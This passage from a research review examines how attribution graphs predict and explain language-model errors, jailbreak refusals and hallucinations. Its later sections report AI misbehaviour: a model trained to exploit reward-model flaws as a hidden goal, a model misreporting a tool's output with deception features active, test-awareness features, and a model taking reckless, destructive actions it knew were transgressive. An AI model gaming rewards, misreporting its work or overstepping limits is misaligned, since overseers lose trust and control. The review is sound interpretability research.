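Without the global statistics, the classifier can't use the output probability or entropy, but it still scores 0.896, compared with 0.765 for the best confidence measure. So its success on arithmetic does not come only from output confidence.

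It is less certain whether the classifier needs a graph. Removing topology, the family of features that describes the graph's shape, lowers the score by only 0.016, though this understates topology's value if the other families carry some of the same information. Some of the node statistics, such as the average activation, could come straight from the transcoders, while others measure influence and do require a graph. A more direct test would train a classifier only on feature counts and activations. If it scored about 0.92, the graph would be adding little. Zhao and colleagues say that their method takes orders of magnitude more computing than ordinary verification, and they present it as a scientific instrument rather than a practical tool.

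The comparison with probes is also less decisive than the scores suggest. The probes in the reasoning study did little better than guessing, and on two of the three tasks they worked best using layer 0, the representation of the words before the model has processed them. This suggests that either the later layers contained no usable signal or the probes failed to detect it.

Probes have done much better on factual questions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 for probes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval. Scores this high are somewhat suspect because a probe can learn how a benchmark was made. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a medical dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the answers with the reference answer in view, so a direction learned from them reflects agreement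 in wording rather than hallucination. The results on factual questions make the near-chance probes a weak baseline, but they don't show that a better probe would match the graph classifier on arithmetic, which is a different task.

The baseline for retrieved documents is also weak because Llama judged its own answers without training, while the graph classifier learned from 500 labelled answers. Llama's judgements also used a fixed cut-off, with an answer counted as correct if "Yes" was more probable than "No". A model that nearly always gives "Yes" the higher probability would be right about half the time on this balanced test, even if its confidence ranked the answers well. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a similar problem: Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418 as a judge, worse than guessing, probably because nobody had tuned the prompt.

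*Grounding Probes* also suggests a control. Its probes detect hallucinations from the activations of a separate model that reads the finished answer, so they don't need access to the model that wrote it. They reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on a question-answering dataset they had not been trained on. Researchers could likewise compute attribution graphs on a second model as it reads the first model's reasoning. If those graphs identified errors as well as the first model's graphs, the signal would be in the text and would reveal little about how the first model went wrong.

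A fair test of an attribution graph's value would be to add it to a good detector and measure the improvement. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds a measure of the attention graph's shape to the inputs of four existing verifiers, so each verifier can be compared with and without it. Attention graphs differ from attribution graphs, but the same design would work for both.

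### Repairing a step by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues also used their classifier to find errors they could repair. In one problem, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and its inputs included an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this activation to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they held that feature at zero and reran the step, Llama added 7 to get 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147.

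In a second problem, −(5 + (4 × 9)), Llama reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. This time the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, and Llama then multiplied 41 by −1 to get the correct answer, −41.

These grade 2 results show that the features can affect the error. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next word, so suppressing one that promotes multiplication may stop the model from writing "multiply" without showing why it got the operation wrong.

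The classifier could not have made these repairs by itself. Its inputs include the highest activation but not the meaning of the feature responsible, so a person had to identify the feature. One repair weakened multiplication and the other strengthened it. The researchers don't report how often such repairs work or how often they damage correct steps.

He and colleagues describe a similar repair, also a single case, in a program that searches a sorted list. Gemma wrote a line that could make the search loop forever. Suppressing one feature, which they interpret as a preference for greedy matching, made Gemma write the correct line.

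### Does the signal match a known mechanism?

None of these classifiers tests the known-entity account of hallucination. A count of active features doesn't show whether one of them is a known-entity feature firing when the model lacks the answer. Researchers could test the account by giving a classifier the activity of the known-answer and "can't answer" features, and checking whether it forecasts invented answers better than a classifier that uses the general statistics. Zhao and colleagues suggest moving towards classifiers that use what individual features mean.

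Guo and colleagues come closest to naming a mechanism for the errors. They gave Llama 667 questions with a mixture of helpful and unhelpful documents. When Llama answered correctly, more influence flowed among the words of the question, especially in the first eight layers. When it was wrong, more flowed from the question to parts of the answer that matched the documents. They infer that the model had relied on text that resembled the question before it had properly processed the question itself. In one example, Llama was asked which character a singer played in a film and gave the singer's name.

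They then changed the model's attention to counteract this pattern. In early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports their explanation, but they appear to have found the pattern and tested the change on the same 667 questions. They also don't show that their error classifier relies on this pattern rather than on the general shape of the graph.

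Other graph studies explain errors without forecasting them. In a grade 1 result, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traced a wrong answer on a mathematics problem and found that most of the influence on it came from built-in biases, especially the start-of-text marker, and very little from the reasoning in the prompt.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rude or irrelevant words cause factual errors. The researchers added a single word to the end of 900 questions and limited the models to one-token answers. Strong profanity cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.6%, but random words such as "banana" cut it to 15.7%, so toxicity was not the main problem for that model. Profanity cut GPT-5-nano's accuracy less, from 64.7% to 62.0%. When models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

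The researchers then computed attribution graphs for three small models. They called the features whose activity varied least across the different added words "core" and those whose activity varied most "variant". On a set of science questions, profanity raised the average activity of the variant features by 163% and lowered that of the core features by 39%. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words divert computation from stable reasoning, which might explain the errors.

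But the researchers chose the variant features because their activity changes with the added word, so a large change is partly a result of the selection. The most active features in their examples mostly represent the added words themselves, such as "banana" or an insult. A feature for "banana" fires when the word is present, whether or not the model answers correctly. The study compares averages across kinds of added word and does not train a classifier to predict errors. To test whether the graphs could forecast errors, the researchers would need to hold the added word fixed and check whether the variant features had more influence on questions the model got wrong.

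## What in the model's computation do the graphs leave out?

An attribution graph leaves out much of what determines how the model will behave on a different prompt. It doesn't show why attention moved one piece of information rather than another, or which inactive features were close to activating, and some of the influence on the output comes from error nodes that nobody can interpret. An explanation that is correct for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the model's behavior on another. Anthropic's researchers pointed out most of these gaps in 2025, and they and others have since tried to close some of them.

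### Why attention went where it did

Researchers freeze attention when they compute a graph, so the graph shows what an attention head carried between two tokens but not why the head attended to the earlier one. In one simple test, a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", and Haiku adds "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one. That edge is accurate, but it doesn't help predict what Haiku would write if the text had mentioned two aunts.

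The graphs for the word puzzle had the same gap. The dangerous topic and the request to make something were both in the text, but attention apparently hadn't combined them. To predict which other disguises would work, a researcher would have to know what makes the attention heads combine a topic with a request. The gap mainly prevents grade 3 predictions, which are about failure on a newly written input. It can also make grade 2 predictions about interventions wrong, as when unfreezing attention reversed the effect of removing the "new sentence" features.

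The method that Kamath and colleagues developed for splitting up attention scores goes some way towards filling this gap. It breaks down a head's score for an earlier token as follows:

score = sum over pairs of (feature activation at the attending token × feature activation at the attended token × fixed weight for the pair)

Other terms cover biases and whatever the features fail to reproduce. In the Aunt Sally text, the important heads searched both for any name and for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what those heads could match, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

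The researchers also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it clashes, whereas they had expected Haiku to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help Haiku check whether 18 + 5 is 23. This reuse could support predictions about unseen questions, although the interventions were grade 2.

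Explaining one token's score is not enough to predict how much attention it will get, because a head converts its scores into shares that add up to 1. If one token scores 3 and another scores 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the next prompt contains a third token that scores 5, the first token's share falls to 12%, though its score stays the same. The method calculates the scores of competing tokens, but a person still has to search for the inhibitory effects that matter.

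Attention heads also compensate for one another. In the Aunt Sally test, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and on fewer than half as many when they froze the rest. The new graphs explain more about a single prompt, but they use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. An edge through an MLP is therefore no longer an activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and it may hold only for that prompt.

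### Features that stayed silent

An attribution graph contains only active features. When a model fails to refuse, the features for refusal stay inactive, so the graph leaves them out. Lindsey and colleagues say their method struggles to explain why a model did *not* do something, such as refuse a harmful request.

Suppose a refusal feature receives 4 from the topic of a request and −5 from a feature for fiction. Its total is −1, so it doesn't fire. A second refusal feature receives no input. The graph omits both features, so it can't show that only the first would fire if the next prompt dropped the fictional frame. This blocks grade 3. It also limits grade 4, ranking unseen inputs by risk, because the ranking should depend on how close a refusal feature came to firing.

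Comparing the Batkin and Jordan prompts got around this problem in the hallucination study. But a new prompt doesn't come with a suitable second prompt to compare it with, and the choice of that second prompt can determine the result, as it did in Wagle and colleagues' study of jailbreaks.

Anthropic's researchers have suggested removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. With an average of 235 active features per token, a 100-token prompt could require 23,500 removals. The search would still miss a feature suppressed by two others if either one alone could keep it inactive.

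### Input from error nodes

Error nodes are the biggest problem on unusual prompts. Anthropic's researchers tried to trace why Haiku had refused a request, written with scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. A transcoder learns from a sample of text and is likely to do worst on text unlike that sample. Since attackers write such text, this gap is most serious at grade 5, the test on new kinds of input. It also affects predictions of hallucination, because the transcoder is less likely to have learned features for obscure people.

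Two scores measure how much of a graph is readable. Completeness is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. For one prompt in the 18-layer research model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61.

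The second score is lower because losses compound. If features account for 90% of the input at each of five steps, they account for only 59% of the influence along the whole chain. A mechanism with many steps is therefore harder to trace, even when features account for most of the input at each step.

Open tools now score well on these measures. Draye and colleagues report completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for their library, CLT-Forge, on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Those figures don't show how much a graph would capture on a scrambled prompt. But researchers can compute both scores for each prompt, so they can at least distrust a graph when its scores are low.

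### The same output by different steps

A replacement model can also produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. For example, a function that turns 2 into 4 might double its input or square it, and those two rules give different results for 3, namely 6 and 9.

To measure this risk, Anthropic's researchers made the same changes to the activations of the original and replacement models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Grade 2 predictions from the graph are therefore less reliable when they concern distant effects, and so are forecasts for new prompts when they rely on those effects.

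Interventions on the original model catch some of these errors, but most published interventions are coarse. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and check only whether the effect goes in the expected direction. They also try the change at several layers and report the layer with the largest effect. These choices make a positive result easier to get, so a positive result supports the outline of a circuit more than its details.

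### One concept, many features

The features may be too specific. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, although a person reading any one of the graphs might well have labelled a feature "say 'during'".

If five features each cover a fifth of requests about weapons, a graph for one request may show only one of them. A monitor based on that feature will miss the other four-fifths of requests, which undermines grade 4. At grade 3, if a new prompt uses a different feature for the same job, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the mechanism is absent. Such a difference in features could explain why no features specific to making the object appeared when Haiku refused the prompt with the spaced-out name, though nobody has shown this.

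Larger transcoders generally leave less of the model's computation in error nodes, but their features also tend to be more specific, so reducing the error can worsen the problem of overly specific features.

Labels are another source of error. For addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and found they had mislabelled many features when they had only example texts. They thought one feature meant that the sum ends in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Refusal features can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of inputs to test them on.

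In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to group features automatically. A language model lists the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five related prompts. Their program records which words each feature responds to across these prompts. It then uses fixed rules to classify each feature as detecting a word, detecting a broader concept, marking a relationship or promoting a certain output. Finally, it groups features that have the same role and name.

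For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83. A published grouping by hand used 21 features in five groups and had a completeness of 0.70. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed those for one item, such as Oakland, and amplified those for another, such as Dallas, to see whether the model would switch to the second item's answer:

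| Question | Pairs of items | Automatic groups | Most influential features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 90 | 77.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

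The controls show that the grouping matters, since intervening on the most influential features without regard to their meaning rarely worked. On the 49 swaps where a comparison with human labels was possible, the automatic and human groups did about equally well, succeeding 40 and 38 times. But the test was generous, because a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for a better intervention strength when the default failed.

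These are grade 2 results on short factual questions. The method would be harder to apply to jailbreaks because it starts from a list of the prompt's concepts, and that list might omit the dangerous concept in a disguised request.

### From one token to the whole model

Each graph explains one output token, but many failures develop over a whole reply. The word puzzle needed separate graphs for the spelled name, the start of the instructions and the word "However". A reply of 200 tokens would have 200 possible graphs, and choosing which to read usually requires knowing where the reply went wrong. Lindsey and colleagues had also not scaled their method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens, so grade 3 is out of reach for failures that build up over a long exchange. For grade 4, Zhao and colleagues avoided reading graphs one by one, but their classifier did not use the meanings of the features.

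Global weights are meant to describe the model without reference to any one prompt. They use the fixed part of the connection between two features and work well in narrow domains. When Anthropic's researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most connections made sense. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 got input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. In principle, someone could use these connections to predict which answers the model will favour on a sum nobody has run.

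Outside narrow domains, interference (large weights between features that never fire together) makes the connections between features hard to interpret. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest raw connections had no clear relation to games. The correction used in the refusal study removed many of these.

But the correction can drastically reorder the connections. Suppose one connection has a raw weight of 0.1, and the correction multiplies it by 30 because the source is very active whenever the target is. Another has a raw weight of 2, and the correction multiplies it by 0.5. The corrected weights are 3 and 1, so the connection with the lower raw weight now ranks first. A new jailbreak may activate features together that rarely coincide in ordinary text, and the correction reduces the weights between such features. Global weights in this form also leave out connections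 through attention. They are therefore least reliable at grade 5, where a prompt-independent map would be most useful.

Researchers have also checked the method against known mechanisms. The graphs for addition showed rules of thumb that other researchers had found by different means. Draye and colleagues mention a replication of the "greater-than" mechanism, a circuit for comparing numbers, but say that applications of cross-layer transcoders remain limited. Replications are good evidence that the tools can find real mechanisms, but weaker evidence that they can discover unknown ones, because the researchers knew what to look for.

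### What it costs to read a graph

All these gaps lower the overall success rate, which is about a quarter of the prompts tried. Lindsey and colleagues call the successes they chose to publish existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context but not how common it is.

If reading each graph takes an hour or two, 200 prompts would take about 300 hours, before any follow-up experiments, and yield insight on perhaps 50 of them. Those 50 would skew toward short, ordinary prompts, because the method works best on them. Even on short prompts, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the method captures only a fraction of the total computation.

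Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the method in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They say they may "get lucky" and catch some problems but are very likely to miss important ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and a graph-based audit has a 25% chance of finding it if it exists. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model contains the mechanism falls only to about 7.7%. An audit with a 95% chance of finding it would lower that figure to about 0.6%.

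The researchers respond that simpler tools can test the hypotheses a graph supplies, which answers part of the objection. If a graph suggests a false explanation, a test on a thousand new prompts should expose it, whether the mistake came from a bad label or an unfaithful transcoder. But such a test can't recover an explanation that is missing from the graph, and missing explanations are the main danger with silent features and attention. The researchers describe the method as a stepping stone and expect to replace it.

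The researchers also tried this on a model that others had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score replies during training. A feature for those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever their topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One of the model's unwanted habits was adding a verse about the poem it had just written, and suppressing features of this kind cut the chance of this from about 48% to 12%. The researchers knew the hidden goal beforehand, so this was not a blind audit. But they hadn't expected the feature to be active all the time, and auditors could look for similar always-active features in other models before seeing any bad behaviour.

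### Graphs in pre-release assessments

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, was the company's first system card to include evaluations that used mechanistic interpretability. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which Anthropic used an attribution graph to explain a failure that other tests had already found.

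Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a software tool's output. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model meant to deceive.

The graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, attention to that earlier answer outweighed attention to the tool's output. This explanation depends on where the model attended, and according to the card, the researchers used their updated method, which traces attention.

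This doesn't fully rule out deception, though, because features for deception and mistakes became active after the model had written 491. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in words. Its descriptions of the activations after the false report mentioned a deceptive response. Anthropic concludes that the model did not make the substitution intentionally but then recognised it as misleading.

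This explanation of a known failure is grade 1, but it suggests a grade 3 test. If the account is right, Opus 4.6 should misreport a faulty tool's output when it can solve the problem while reading, and report the output correctly when the problem is too hard to solve in advance.

Other tools in the same assessment came closer to giving a warning. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In five such transcripts, the activation oracle's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model started writing in it. The model switched languages in all five, so they don't show how often the same signal would be a false alarm.

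While training the model, Anthropic also monitored features related to being tested. Genuine activations appeared in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts and led the researchers to several kinds of training task that the model represented as possible tests. They didn't need a graph to find these tasks. The model usually also wrote that it might be in a test, so a search of the transcripts might have found many of the same cases.

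The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 starts with a behaviour and then explains it, which is the more common order. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.
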